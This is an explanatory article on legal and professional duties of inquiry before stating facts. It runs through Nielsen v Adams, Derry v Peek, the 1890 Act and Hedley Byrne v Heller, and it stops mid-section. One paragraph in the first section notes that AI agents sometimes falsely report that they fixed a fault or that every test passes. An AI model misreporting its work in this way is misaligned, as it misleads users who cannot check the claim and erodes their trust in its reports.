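# Legal and professional standards of reasonable inquiry before certifying facts

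## What it means to have a duty to inquire before stating a fact

A duty of inquiry requires a person to look into a matter before making a statement about it. The duty rarely applies in ordinary conversation, so a person can tell a friend that a shop closes at six without calling the shop first. Law and the professions impose it mostly where other people will act on a statement and cannot easily check it themselves. Lawyers owe it when they sign court papers, and auditors owe it before they give an opinion on a company's accounts. Banks that sell a company's new securities also have a reason to check, because careful checking can give them a defense if the sales documents turn out to be false. Many of these statements are certifications, in which a person formally vouches, often by signing, for facts and for the checking behind them.

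The duty exists because a speaker can honestly believe something false that a few minutes of checking would have corrected. A rule against lying does not cover such statements, and a rule against all false statements would also punish people who checked carefully and were still wrong. Courts, legislatures and professional bodies have had to decide how much checking is enough, and they have set different standards for different speakers.

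In January 1984, Don Nielsen toured a house in West Point, Nebraska, and noticed a sump pump in the basement. The owner, Orlene Adams, told him it dealt with a little moisture at the foot of the stairs. He asked whether she had had water problems elsewhere in the basement, and she replied, "Absolutely not." He looked around, saw no water and bought the house. About a month after he took possession, spring rain flooded the basement. When he pulled off the wall paneling, he found that years of water had rotted the studs behind it. According to the Nebraska Supreme Court's 1986 opinion in *Nielsen v. Adams*, which opens Open Casebook's *Misrepresentation* chapter, Adams said she hadn't mentioned earlier leaks because she believed the problem was fixed. The jury sided with her, but the Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had misdescribed the required intent, so the appeal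 never settled what she had believed.

Suppose three other sellers give the same answer about the same basement. One remembers the flood and lies. Another has never looked behind the paneling or asked anyone about it, yet answers as if she had. The third paid an inspector to open the walls, and he found nothing because the leak was in a spot that even a competent inspector would not have reached. The buyer suffers the same damage in each case.

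The seller who never looked can be blamed even though she believed what she told the buyer. To explain why, the Nebraska court quoted Prosser and Keeton's treatise on torts, which reasons that someone who asserts a fact positively implies that she has the information to back it. If she knows she lacks that information, she deceives her listener about how much she knows, even if she is not deceiving him about the basement. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States et al. ex rel. Schutte et al. v. SuperValu Inc* (2023) contains a similar point about a plumber who tells a homeowner that his work complied with state law. His statement is partly about the law, but it also implies facts about the pipes, and the homeowner may justifiably rely on those.

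### The ladder of fault

Lawyers grade false statements by what the speaker was thinking or should have been thinking. Proof of a worse state of mind satisfies any rule that requires only a lesser one. The *Model Penal Code* (hosted by UMKC) makes this explicit. It is a template for criminal statutes from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practitioners. Its definitions are also used well beyond criminal law.

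A false statement is most culpable when the speaker has actual knowledge that it is false. Suppose a seller watched water run down her basement wall last April and tells the buyer that the basement has always been dry. She is at fault whether or not she had a duty to inquire. Her knowledge may be hard to prove, however, because a jury has to infer it from what she did.

One level down is willful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact that one believes is probably true. This seller has smelled damp and seen stains spreading from under the paneling. When a contractor offers to remove a panel, she tells him to leave it alone because she wants to be able to say she has never seen any water.

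The leading modern American authority is the Supreme Court case *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). SEB, a French company, held a U.S. patent on a deep fryer with a cool outer surface. Sunbeam, an American company, ordered fryers from Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no U.S. patent markings, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer would infringe any patent, but did not tell him that the design was a copy. He missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the product.

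SEB sued Pentalpha for, among other things, inducing others to infringe, which requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent. The lower appeals court had thought it enough that Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that test as too loose and set out two requirements for willful blindness:

1. The defendant must subjectively believe that there is a high probability that the fact exists.
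2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

Pentalpha still lost. Its president held many U.S. patents and knew that goods made for foreign markets rarely carry U.S. patent markings. The Court could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to prepare a claim of plausible deniability.

*Global-Tech* concerned conduct rather than a false statement, but the idea behind it had already appeared in a case about certification, *Spurr v. United States* (1899), which the Court cited. The defendant in *Spurr* was a bank officer accused of willfully certifying checks that the customer's account could not cover. The Court wrote that an officer broke that law if he purposely kept himself ignorant of whether the customer had the money.

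Justice Kennedy, dissenting alone in *Global-Tech*, objected that willful blindness is not knowledge, because a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is not so. He also doubted that blindness is always as blameworthy as knowledge, and gave the example of a defense lawyer who avoids finding out whether his client is lying on the stand. The *Model Penal Code* addresses his first objection by treating awareness of a high probability as knowledge unless the person actually believes that the fact does not exist. The majority's two requirements contain no such exception. But a rule confined to strict knowledge rewards the seller for sending the contractor away.

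Recklessness means making a statement with indifference to whether it is true. This seller knows that the previous owner put up the paneling after a flood. She has no idea whether anyone repaired the wall behind it, but she says "absolutely not" because she wants the sale. She is reckless because she knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that she is wrong and speaks anyway, even though she has taken no step to avoid learning the truth and may not think a leak especially likely. She could have avoided the fault without inspecting the wall, by telling the buyer that she did not know.

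The boundary between deliberate ignorance and recklessness is less sharp than *Global-Tech* suggests. The False Claims Act prohibits defrauding the federal government, and under the U.S. Code's *False claims* section, a person acts "knowingly" through actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or recklessness. In *SuperValu*, the U.S. Supreme Court described deliberate ignorance under that section as awareness of a "substantial risk" of falsity combined with intentional avoidance, which is a lower threshold than the "high probability" in *Global-Tech*. The lower threshold makes little difference under that statute, since recklessness is enough, but it would matter under a law that requires knowledge.

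Negligence is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take. A seller can be negligent even if she sincerely believes that her basement is dry. If she has walked past stains for years without wondering about them, she has missed a red flag, a sign that would lead a reasonable person to check further. The *Model Penal Code* reserves criminal negligence for a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, but civil liability usually requires less. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law quoted in vLex's *Negligent Misrepresentation* entry, a person who supplies false information for others' business dealings can be liable for lacking reasonable care or competence in "obtaining or communicating" it. Because the rule covers "obtaining" information, the speaker is responsible for how she gathers the facts as well as how she words them.

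A general duty to inquire begins with the negligence standard. Under standards that require more fault, a seller who suspects nothing is not liable, so she can protect herself by never checking the basement. Negligence requires her to make a reasonable inquiry, which means checking what a competent person would check in the same circumstances.

Liability without fault is at the bottom of the scale. Under such a rule, the seller whose inspector opened the walls and found nothing has to pay even though she did all that anyone could ask. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* explains that patent law has a rule of this kind, because a company that directly infringes a patent is strictly liable. SEB also brought a direct infringement claim against Pentalpha, and what Pentalpha knew did not matter to that claim. Nebraska's courts had once written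 as if the same were true of false statements in general, so that even an innocent and honest one could support a claim. In *Nielsen* the court called that language perhaps broader than it needed to be. Liability without fault works more like a guarantee than a duty to check, because checking makes a false statement less likely but does not excuse one.

### Subjective and objective standards

A court asks what the speaker believed under a subjective standard, and what a reasonable speaker would have done or known under an objective one. Actual knowledge and willful blindness are subjective standards, and negligence is an objective one. Recklessness is usually subjective, though in some civil settings courts also apply it to a person who missed a risk so obvious that she should have seen it.

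An objective standard is usually harsher than a subjective one because it also covers speakers who are honest but careless. *SuperValu* shows that it can also be more lenient. Two pharmacy chains had to report their "usual and customary" prices when they billed government health programs. Whistleblowers alleged that the chains sold many drugs to most cash customers at a discount but reported the higher list price. According to the evidence, Safeway charged $10 for 94% of its cash sales of a 90-day supply of one cholesterol drug, but reported prices as high as $108. Executives had written to each other about possible "issues" with these reports, and one chain told its staff to put nothing in writing about matching competitors' prices.

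The appeals court still ruled for the chains. It reasoned that "usual and customary" is vague, that a reasonable person might have taken it to mean list prices, and that what the executives thought therefore did not matter. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. A speaker who thinks her statement is false is not excused because an honest person could have believed it. The Court compared this to a driver who passes a sign saying "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds" after a police officer has told him that anything above 50 miles an hour is unreasonable. If he then drives at 80, he cannot defend himself by pointing out that somebody else might have read the sign differently.

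An honest belief defeats a claim of fraud however poor its grounds, as the House of Lords held in *Derry v Peek* in 1889. In practice, however, a belief can be so unreasonable that a jury concludes the speaker didn't hold it. Prosser and Keeton noted that this gives courts some leeway to hold speakers to something like a standard of reasonableness even in fraud cases.

### Questions that every standard has to answer

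The rung settles how bad the speaker's conduct must be. It leaves open most of what a careful speaker would want to know beforehand, and the legal and professional standards differ from one another mainly in how they answer these questions:

- What triggers the duty? It may be the act of signing, a direct question like Nielsen's, or a red flag. In *SuperValu* the alleged red flag was a notice of 2006 telling both chains that "usual and customary" meant the discounted price.
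- What counts as checking? Nielsen looked over the basement and saw nothing wrong, because the evidence was behind the paneling. A standard has to fix how far a competent person goes, and whether cost and time are an excuse for stopping earlier.
- When may the speaker rely on someone else? An expert's opinion is worth no more than the facts that the expert received. Pentalpha had a lawyer's letter, and the way it obtained the letter became evidence against it.
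- Who bears the burden of proof, the rule that decides which side must prove a point? Usually the person who relied on the statement, meaning that he acted on it because he took it to be true, has to prove the fault. The Nebraska court put part of the weight on the seller, who escapes liability if she shows that she had a reasonable basis for her belief. There is a good argument for going further in that direction, since the speaker knows what she checked and is the one who could have kept a record of it.
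- What may the speaker say if the checking is incomplete? "I've never seen water, but I've never looked behind the paneling" would have been an honest answer from a seller who had done nothing at all. It would also have told Nielsen to hire an inspector.
- What follows a breach? The buyer of a wet house can claim his loss. Under the U.S. Code, a false claim costs three times the government's loss plus a penalty of $5,000 to $10,000, before adjustment for inflation. A court may cut the multiple to two for a person who reports the violation within 30 days, before any proceedings have begun, and cooperates fully.

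People now put such questions to AI agents as well as to other people. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. For example, a user asks it to repair a fault in a program, and it reads the files, edits them, runs some tests and stops. It then writes an agent report, a message telling the user what it did and what resulted, such as that it has fixed the fault and every test passes. These reports are sometimes false, and the user is often in Nielsen's position. The sentence "every test passes" reads the same whether the agent ran all the tests, a few of them or none. Many products display a short summary instead of the full record of the agent's steps. Where the full record is available, it can run to hundreds of entries, which the user may lack the skill to judge. Reading them all would also take up much of the time the user hoped to save by using the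 agent.

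## Fraud and honest belief in Derry v Peek

The civil action for fraud is called deceit. In *Derry v. Peek* (1889), a case about a tramway, the House of Lords held that an honest belief defeats the action, however poor the grounds for that belief.

### The tramway prospectus

In 1882 Parliament passed a special Act for the Plymouth, Devonport and District Tramways Company. General tramway law required a company to use animals to pull its carriages unless its own Act provided for some other power. This company's Act allowed it to use horses, or steam if the Board of Trade, a government department, consented.

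In February 1883 the directors issued a prospectus, the document in which a company invites the public to buy its shares. They stated in it that the special Act gave the company "the right to use steam or mechanical motive power, instead of horses," and predicted a considerable saving. They did not mention the Board of Trade. Sir Henry Peek bought shares and said he had believed the right was absolute. The Board then refused to allow steam except on certain parts of the line, and the company failed. In 1885 Peek sued five directors for deceit.

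All five directors gave evidence. Wilde, a barrister who also sat on the board of a London tramway company, knew that the Act required the Board of Trade's consent. He thought the Board had practically given it, because it had seen the plans for steam before the Act passed and had not objected. Pethick believed that the Board could not refuse once the company met its reasonable requirements. Wakefield presumed that consent would come, and Derry said that he did not think about the question when the prospectus went out. Moore had heard the company's solicitors tell the directors that everything was in order for steam, and he understood that the company already had the consent.

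Four of the five, all except Wilde, had improperly taken money from the company's promoters, which gave them a reason to publish whatever the promoters wanted. But the trial judge, Mr Justice Stirling, watched them testify, believed them and dismissed the claim.

### Not caring and not taking care

The Court of Appeal reversed his decision without finding that anyone had lied. Lord Justice Cotton held that a speaker is liable in deceit for a false statement made "recklessly, or without care whether it is true or false," which he took to mean without any reasonable ground for believing it. He thought that directors who ask the public for money have a duty to make sure they have such grounds. He said that he did not accuse these directors of intending a fraud. The other two judges agreed that an honest belief was a defense only if it was reasonable.

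Moore was most at risk from this test. Peek's lawyers conceded in the House of Lords that he could be liable only if an honest but unreasonable belief was enough for deceit. Under the Court of Appeal's approach, a judge would ask whether Moore should have read the Act himself or asked to see the Board's letter of consent. If honesty is the test, the judge asks only whether he believed what he had understood from the solicitors.

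The Lords unanimously restored Stirling's decision. Lord Herschell, who gave the fullest speech, objected that Cotton had confused two states of mind. Someone who is careless whether a statement is true has no real belief in it, but someone who forms a belief carelessly may still hold it sincerely. Lord Justice Bowen put this more briefly in *Angus v Clifford* (1891), explaining that "not caring" in this setting "did not mean not taking care, it meant indifference to the truth." Suppose a stranger asks two people at a station when the last train leaves. One has no idea and says "ten o'clock" to get rid of him, which is indifference to the truth. The other gives the same answer because he has misread the timetable, but he believes it.

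Herschell concluded that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it in any of these ways:

1. knowing that it is false;
2. without believing that it is true;
3. recklessly, "careless whether it be true or false."

Lord Herschell listed recklessness separately but regarded it as an instance of speaking without belief. Someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true has not formed a belief that it is, so he claims a belief he doesn't hold when he asserts it. Speaking without belief is slightly wider, because it also covers a person who cares but cannot decide, and states one answer as fact anyway. A liar also lacks honest belief, since he thinks the statement is false. An honest belief that the statement is true therefore rules out all three kinds of fraud.

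Herschell's reasoning resembles Prosser and Keeton's but concerns belief rather than information. A listener assumes that a speaker at least believes what he asserts, so a speaker who lacks that belief deceives the listener, even without wishing to cheat or injure anyone.

To show that the law had always required proof of fraud, Herschell reviewed a century of cases. In one, *Taylor v. Ashton*, a jury had cleared a bank's directors of fraud but found them guilty of gross negligence in what they told investors. The court refused to hold them liable in deceit.

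### Missing grounds as evidence

At a trial for deceit, a court may still conclude from a speaker's poor grounds for a belief that he never held it, even if he swears that he did.

Herschell applied this test to the tramway directors by asking whether a reasonable man with their knowledge and means of finding out more might have believed what they claimed to have believed. He was strongly convinced that such a man might. General Hutchinson, who reported on the tramway to the Board of Trade and obviously knew the Act, had made the same mistake, which helped the directors. He too wrote that the Act authorised the company to use mechanical power over its whole system.

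Poor grounds for a statement are therefore evidence of fraud, but they are not fraud themselves. This distinction decides cases in which the judge finds that the speaker had little basis for his statement but honestly believed it. Such a speaker is liable for deceit under the Court of Appeal's rule but not under the Lords'. Bowen warned in *Angus v Clifford* that courts easily confuse carelessness with dishonesty, since the evidence of dishonesty often consists of "gross want of caution." A judge has to weigh that evidence and then decide separately whether the speaker was dishonest.

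Herschell would also treat a speaker who "shut his eyes to the facts, or purposely abstained from inquiring into them," as having no honest belief and as being just as fraudulent as a liar. This is close to the willful blindness of *Global-Tech*, although Herschell did not specify how likely the speaker must think it is that the hidden fact exists.

Whether the tramway directors deserved to win on these principles is open to dispute. Lord Bramwell, who agreed with the result, thought they certainly knew the truth and so knew their statement was untrue. He excused them because a man may know something without having it in mind, or may not think it worth mentioning. He added that the truth would have sold the shares just as well, and that Peek's own evidence suggested he would have been content with it. Chest of Books' *Sec 1513 Conscious Error Without Fraud*, a page from an old contracts treatise,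 calls it "incredible" that all the directors supposed they already had the right to use steam, and credits Bramwell alone with facing what the decision involved.

Bramwell's reasoning is hard to defend as a general rule because a plaintiff can seldom prove which of the facts a director knew were on his mind as he read a draft. Herschell reached the same result on the narrower ground that the directors regarded the consent as a formality and so thought their statement substantially true. His reasoning at least requires a mistaken belief that a court can test against the facts.

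### The speaker who never looks

The first argument for protecting honest speakers is that fraud is a serious accusation against a person's character. Bramwell thought that believing something without good reason showed at most a "mental culpability," not a moral one. He gave the example of an employer asked about a servant's character, who has to say what he believes, however badly he formed his opinion. If bad reasoning counted as fraud, a sensible employer would refuse to answer, and honest people in business would have similar reasons to keep quiet.

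Under the Lords' decision, a person who enters a contract because of a false statement can still ask a court to cancel it, even if the statement was innocent. Peek originally asked for this, but he later dropped the company from the case and sought only damages from the directors. Cancellation is worth little, however, once the company that took the money has collapsed.

One objection to the rule is that it rewards people for not looking. A director who reads the Act learns that the right to use steam depends on consent, so if he then publishes an unqualified claim, he has to explain why he thought it was true. A director who leaves the Act to the solicitors has no such knowledge to explain. Herschell's remark about shutting one's eyes covers a director who avoids the Act because he suspects a problem, but not one who isn't curious.

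Herschell did not deny this. He reached his conclusion "with some reluctance," and thought that people who issue a prospectus ought to be vigilant about its accuracy. He saw much to be said for making that moral duty a legal one, but thought that only Parliament should do it, because judges who stretched "fraud" to cover carelessness would blur a useful distinction. His answer depends on some other rule covering careless speakers, and English courts did not develop a general rule for negligent misstatement until the following century.

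### Parliament's reply

The law on company prospectuses soon changed. Herschell himself introduced the bill that became the Directors Liability Act 1890 to the House of Lords (Hansard, *HL Deb 15 July 1890 vol 346 cc1696-711*). He told the House that existing law could deal with fraud. The bill was aimed at honest people who had published untrue statements without reasonable grounds for believing them.

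Under the Act, a director had to compensate investors for losses caused by an untrue statement in a prospectus unless he could show that he believed it on reasonable grounds. The rule outlived the Act. The Irish Statute Book's *Companies (Consolidation) Act, 1908* (1908) gives a director a defense for a statement made on his own authority if he "had reasonable ground to believe" it and did believe it until the company allotted the shares.

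The bill that came from the House of Commons would also have required a director to prove that he had made "reasonable inquiry and examination," but a Lords committee took those words out. Critics complained that this gutted the measure, and some said it should be called the "Directors' Immunity Bill."

Herschell defended the deletion in the House of Lords (Hansard, *HL Deb 08 August 1890 vol 348 cc226-47*). He gave the example of a director who is told by two of the most eminent financiers in London that Egypt needs a new bank. The director already has reasonable grounds to believe it and could make no further useful inquiry. Where a case did call for investigation, Herschell argued, no court would accept that a director who skipped it had reasonable grounds. On this view, the duty of inquiry is part of the requirement of reasonable grounds and applies only when a sensible person would feel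 the need to look further. The reasoning is sound for a judge deciding a case afterwards, but it gives less help to a director beforehand, because the phrase "reasonable ground to believe" does not specify when he has to start checking.

The peers also argued about the burden of proof. Viscount Bury protested that the bill presumed a man guilty until he proved himself innocent (Hansard, *HL Deb 05 August 1890 vol 347 cc1864-86*). Lord Selborne worried about a director who had lost his mind by the time of the trial and could no longer explain himself. Herschell thought the change would make little difference. Even in a fraud case, he said, once the plaintiff proves that a statement was untrue, the person who made it has to give some answer.

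The sharpest disagreement in that debate was over whether a director who quotes an engineer's report should have to show that he had reason to think the engineer competent. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Halsbury, thought not. He argued that the director states only that the engineer wrote the report, which is true, and that investors can judge the engineer for themselves. Bramwell replied that anyone who quotes an expert implies that he believes him to be competent and honest. He said that if the director admitted he knew nothing about the engineer, nobody would "care a fig" for the report. He also described how a promoter might go from one respectable engineer to another until he found one willing to give the opinion he wanted.

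Herschell later added the example of an imaginary Don Guzman Blanco of Iquique, who praises an enterprise in Peru. A small investor in England cannot find out who he is, but the people selling the shares can ask. Herschell and Bramwell had the stronger argument, but the Lords voted 34 to 17 to remove the requirement. New Zealand's *Promoters’ and Directors’ Liability Act 1891* contains a compromise, under which a director who fairly reproduces an expert's statement is still liable if somebody proves that he had no reasonable ground to think the expert competent.

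Halsbury and Bramwell both told the House that Peek would have lost even if the bill had been law in 1889. They were probably right, since Herschell thought a reasonable man might have believed what the directors believed. *Derry* is therefore an awkward example of its own rule, because the Lords decided that unreasonable belief was not fraud in a case where they might well have found the belief reasonable.

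Some companies may have tried to escape the Act almost at once. Hansard's *HC Deb 09 March 1891 vol 351 c472* records a member of Parliament asking about prospectuses under which applicants for shares would "waive all rights to compensation" under the Act. The Attorney General had not seen any but thought it quite possible that they existed.

### "I have checked this"

The Act of 1890 covered only documents that invited the public to invest. Elsewhere, a plaintiff who alleged fraud still had to prove that the speaker had not been honest, either about what he believed the main fact to be or about how he knew it.

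American law puts this in writing. Under section 526 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a misrepresentation is fraudulent if the speaker

- knows or believes that the matter is not as he represents it;
- does not have the confidence in its accuracy that he states or implies; or
- knows that he does not have the basis for it that he states or implies.

A speaker can be liable under the clause about basis even if he sincerely believes he is right. If he implies that he has inspected a boiler when he has only heard good things about it, his belief that the boiler is sound is no defense to the false claim about his grounds. New York's highest court used a related idea against auditors in *Ultramares*. The standard is still subjective, so a speaker who wrongly thinks his grounds are good does not commit fraud, because he does not know that he lacks them.

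English judges had faced the same problem long before *Derry*. In *Haycraft v. Creasy*, which Herschell discussed, the defendant told the plaintiff "of my own knowledge" that he could safely give a Miss R. credit for any amount. The defendant believed this, but he was wrong. Lord Kenyon thought this was fraud, because the defendant had claimed to know something he did not know. The other judges found for the defendant. They took his words as a strong expression of opinion, since nobody can do more than form an opinion about another person's credit.

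A modern English case shows how hard it is to base fraud on an implied claim. According to Maitland Chambers' *FoodCo UK LLP (T/A Muffin Break) & Ors v Henry Boot Developments*, a developer marketed a site beside the M20 motorway with a forecast of 88,000 visitors a week. The forecast proved wildly optimistic, and the developer's tenants alleged fraud. The court ruled against them in 2010, holding that they had to show that the developer itself understood the forecast as implying that there were reasonable grounds for it, not only that a listener took it that way.

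A speaker who says "I have checked this" avoids much of that difficulty, because he states the basis for his claim. Suppose the tramway company's solicitor had told the directors, "The company has an absolute right to use steam. I have checked this." He would have made one claim about the law and another about what he had done.

If he had never opened the Act but felt certain from memory, his honest belief would keep the claim about steam from being fraudulent. His claim to have checked would still be fraud, both in the first of Herschell's forms and under section 526, because he knew it was false when he made it.

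Suppose instead that he had asked his clerk, who told him that steam was allowed. Some people would call that checking, while others would expect him to have read the Act. Whether he was dishonest depends on what he thought the directors would take checking to mean. If he knew they would picture him reading the Act, he knowingly claimed a basis he did not have. He could also have read the Act, come away unsure about the clause on consent, and given the directors a firm answer anyway. He would then have checked, but implied a confidence he lacked.

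A false claim to have checked does not automatically entitle the listener to damages. The directors would have to show that they acted on it and lost money as a result. If the right to use steam had turned out to be absolute, the lie would have cost them nothing. But such a lie is often easier to prove than a false claim of belief, because checking is an event, and a court can ask when the solicitor read the Act, which copy he used and whether he made a note.

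Neither *Derry* nor section 526 would have required the solicitor to look at the Act, so long as he did not claim or imply that he had. If he had read it but missed the words about consent, he would have told the truth about checking and honestly believed his answer. The directors could then complain only that he had checked badly, which would require a claim in negligence.

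## Careless statements in Hedley Byrne v Heller

For seventy years after *Derry v Peek*, English law mostly confined claims for careless words to people who had a contract with the speaker. An accountant's client could sue over careless advice, because a professional who takes paid work promises to do it with reasonable care. Anyone else who read the same advice and lost money could usually sue only if the accountant had been dishonest. The House of Lords changed this in 1963 in *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd* (reported in 1964), a case about a bank's reference.

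### The gap after 1889

In *Low v Bouverie* (1891), a man considering lending money against someone's interest in a trust asked the trustee whether anyone already had a claim on that interest. The trustee named some charges but forgot six earlier mortgages, although the deed appointing him four years before mentioned them. The Court of Appeal held that he owed the inquirer only honesty. Lord Diplock later observed, in the Privy Council's *The Mutual Life and Citizen's Assurance Company Limited v Clive Raleigh Evatt* (1970), that the only skill the trustee needed to answer correctly was the ability to see that he should look at the deed.

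The Lords recognized an exception in *Nocton v Lord Ashburton* (1914). Nocton, a solicitor, advised his client Lord Ashburton to release part of the property that secured a loan. The release improved the position of a mortgage in which Nocton had an interest and left Ashburton with too little security. Ashburton sued for fraud. The Lords thought he had failed to prove it but still held Nocton liable, because a solicitor is a fiduciary, someone the law requires to act loyally for another person. Lord Haldane explained that *Derry* had settled the meaning of deceit without abolishing the duties that come with special relationships, although judges had sometimes read it as doing so.

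Few speakers are fiduciaries, however. In *Candler v Crane, Christmas & Co* (1951), a tin-mining company wanted Candler to invest £2,000. Its accountants drew up accounts knowing that the managing director would show them to Candler, and their clerk went through the figures with him. The accounts were badly wrong and, among other errors, listed some of the managing director's property as the company's. Candler invested and lost his money when the company failed. The Court of Appeal held, by two to one, that the accountants owed him no duty of care because he was not their client.

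Lord Justice Denning, dissenting, would have imposed a duty on accountants, surveyors, valuers and others "whose profession and occupation it is to examine books, accounts and other things" and to write reports on which people other than their clients rely. He did not challenge *Derry* or *Low v Bouverie*, because company promoters and trustees do not bring professional skill to their statements. He would have limited an accountant's duty to the person whom the accountant knew the accounts were meant to guide, and to the transaction for which that person wanted them.

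The majority worried about where such liability would stop. Lord Justice Asquith imagined a mapmaker who carelessly leaves a reef off a chart and a captain who trusts the chart and wrecks the *Queen Mary*. He asked whether the mapmaker would have to pay the ship's owners millions of pounds. Denning answered that a mapmaker publishes general information with no particular transaction in mind, while the accountants in *Candler* knew who would use their figures and what for. This answers Asquith well, and the Lords approved Denning's reasoning when they had to limit the new liability in 1990.

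### The reference for Easipower

In 1958 the advertising agency Hedley Byrne was booking television time and newspaper space for Easipower, a maker of electric blankets, on terms that made the agency liable if Easipower failed to pay. In August the agency asked its bank, National Provincial, whether Easipower was creditworthy for £8,000 to £9,000. National Provincial telephoned Heller & Partners, the merchant bank where Easipower had its account.

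Campbell, in *The Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller*, reconstructed the exchange from a transcript of the trial judgment. Lipman Heller, a director of the merchant bank, dictated a note of the call, recording that National Provincial wanted the information "in confidence and without responsibility on our part." He replied that Easipower had recently opened an account and was "respectably constituted and considered good for its normal business engagements." He added that its parent company was in liquidation, that its managing director was trying to buy it, and that he did not believe it would take on commitments it could not meet. He charged nothing for the reference. He did not mention that Easipower had an overdraft of £53,865 and could not survive without his bank's support.

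The agency went ahead with the bookings and lost about £17,000 when Easipower went into liquidation, though it later got a small part of this back. Heller's bank held security for its loans and recovered all of its money with interest. The agency at first alleged both fraud and negligence but dropped the fraud allegation at the start of the trial.

Heller testified that his reference contained three warnings: the account was new, so he could speak only from short experience; he had called Easipower good for its "normal" business without endorsing the figure he was asked about; and Easipower's parent company was in liquidation, so Easipower might soon follow. The trial judge, Mr Justice McNair, accepted that Heller was honest but thought an ordinary reader would not find these warnings in the reference, and held that Heller had been negligent in not making them plain. The agency still lost,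 because McNair thought earlier cases prevented him from finding a duty of care.

The agency lost again in the House of Lords, but for a different reason. The judges held that a speaker can owe a duty of care for his words even without a contract or a fiduciary relationship. Heller's bank owed none because it had answered "without responsibility." Lord Morris wrote that inquirers "cannot accept a reply given with a stipulation and then reject the stipulation." Since the disclaimer settled the case, the Lords did not hear argument on whether the reference had been careless.

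### Accepting responsibility for an answer

The duty in *Hedley Byrne* depends on an assumption of responsibility, which means that the speaker has undertaken, openly or by implication, to be careful for the benefit of the person who will use his answer. Lord Devlin compared this to a contract that lacks only payment. The comparison explains why Heller's disclaimer prevented a duty from arising, rather than excusing the bank from one it already owed, because nobody can reasonably think that a speaker has accepted responsibility when he has just refused it.

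A person who wants damages for a careless statement has to establish the following:

1. The speaker had some special skill, or was in a position where others could reasonably trust his judgment or his ability to inquire carefully.
2. He gave the information to the claimant, or allowed someone to pass it on, when he knew or should have known that the claimant would rely on it.
3. He did so in circumstances that showed he accepted responsibility for taking care.
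4. The claimant did rely on it, it was reasonable to do so, and the speaker should have foreseen this.
5. The speaker took less care than the duty required, and the claimant lost money as a result.

The third condition has attracted the most criticism. Few people who answer a business inquiry consciously accept or refuse legal responsibility. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), Lord Griffiths objected that "assumption of responsibility" has meaning only if it refers to the circumstances in which the law treats a speaker as having accepted responsibility. He preferred to ask whether harm was foreseeable, whether the parties' relationship was close enough, and whether liability would be just and reasonable. Later judges found those questions too vague to decide cases. In the UK Supreme Court's *Steel and another v NRAM Limited* (2018), Lord Wilson reviewed the history and concluded that assumption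 of responsibility remains the foundation of the tort, although courts may have to extend it cautiously to situations it does not easily fit. Lord Griffiths was right that the phrase often states a conclusion, but judges can still apply it by examining what the speaker's words and position would have led a sensible listener to expect.

Lord Reid explained the idea from the speaker's side. Skrine's *Mind Your Words*, a law firm's summary of the tort, repeats his list of what a reasonable person can do when he knows that someone is relying on his skill and judgment:

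- He can keep silent or decline to answer.
- He can answer with a clear qualification that he accepts no responsibility.
- He can simply answer.

A speaker who answers without qualification accepts some responsibility for answering carefully, even if he did not intend to, because he could easily have declined to answer or disclaimed responsibility.

Reid also allowed a speaker to qualify his answer by saying that he gave it without the thought or inquiry a careful answer would need. The trustee in *Low v Bouverie* could have said, "These are the charges I remember, but I haven't looked at the deed." Either qualification protects the speaker, but the one about the deed is much more useful to the lender, because he learns what is missing and where to find it. If the trustee had said "without responsibility" instead, the lender would have learned only that he could not sue. Heller used this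 less helpful kind of disclaimer, so the agency had to guess how much the bank knew and how much it had left out.

Judges soon disagreed about which speakers face Reid's choice. Evatt held a policy with an Australian insurance company and asked it whether a related company was a safe investment. He claimed that the insurer carelessly told him it was, and that he lost money by keeping and adding to his investments there. The majority of the Privy Council decided that, even if this was true, the insurer owed him only honesty. They reasoned that it did not sell investment advice and had not claimed an adviser's skill, so he had no reason to expect an adviser's care. Lord Reid and Lord Morris, who had both sat in *Hedley Byrne*, dissented, and English courts have since tended to prefer their view. The majority's rule is easier to apply, but it excuses a company that gives a confident answer knowing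 a customer is about to act on it, even though the company could have told the customer to ask somebody else.

### How much checking the duty requires

A speaker who accepts a duty of care does not promise to investigate everything. In the Court of Appeal in *Hedley Byrne*, Lord Justice Pearson thought it "wholly unreasonable" to require a banker who gives a free reference to search records, study documents and write a balanced report during business hours. The agency's lawyer conceded that a banker need not make outside inquiries. Pearson reasoned that if the banker may answer from memory or after a quick look at a file, a duty of care adds little to a duty of honesty.

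The Privy Council later took a similar view of the banker's task but said he must show the skill and diligence that people in the business of giving such references generally show. He need not ask outsiders, even if they could make his reference more reliable. But he cannot defend a reference that falls below the usual standard by saying he did his honest best. Where advice calls for expertise, the duty also covers choosing which facts to find out and where to look for them. A surveyor who inspects every room accurately may still be negligent if a competent surveyor would also have gone up into the roof.

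A weakness of taking the standard from ordinary practice is that if every banker answers from memory, each one meets the standard by doing so, however unreliable the answers are. Customers can allow for this only if they know how little bankers check before giving a reference. McNair read Heller's words as a plain endorsement, while Heller thought any banker would see the warnings in them.

Campbell uses this point to argue that Heller was not negligent and that courts should abolish the tort. An agency that wanted a proper investigation of Easipower could have paid accountants for one and sued them under the contract if they did it badly. He thinks it could expect little more from a free telephone call than an honest report of any blatant evidence of bad character. He also cites a note, handwritten by a secretary at the agency, that the bank had given "a fair but guarded report." If the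 note is accurate, the agency noticed the caution that McNair could not find. McNair made no finding about the note because neither party to the conversation could confirm it.

Campbell's account makes McNair's finding of negligence look doubtful. Campbell's case for abolition is weaker, because people often rely on a report that somebody else commissioned. Candler had no contract with the accountants and had little reason to seek one when they were already taking him through their figures.

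### Keeping liability within bounds

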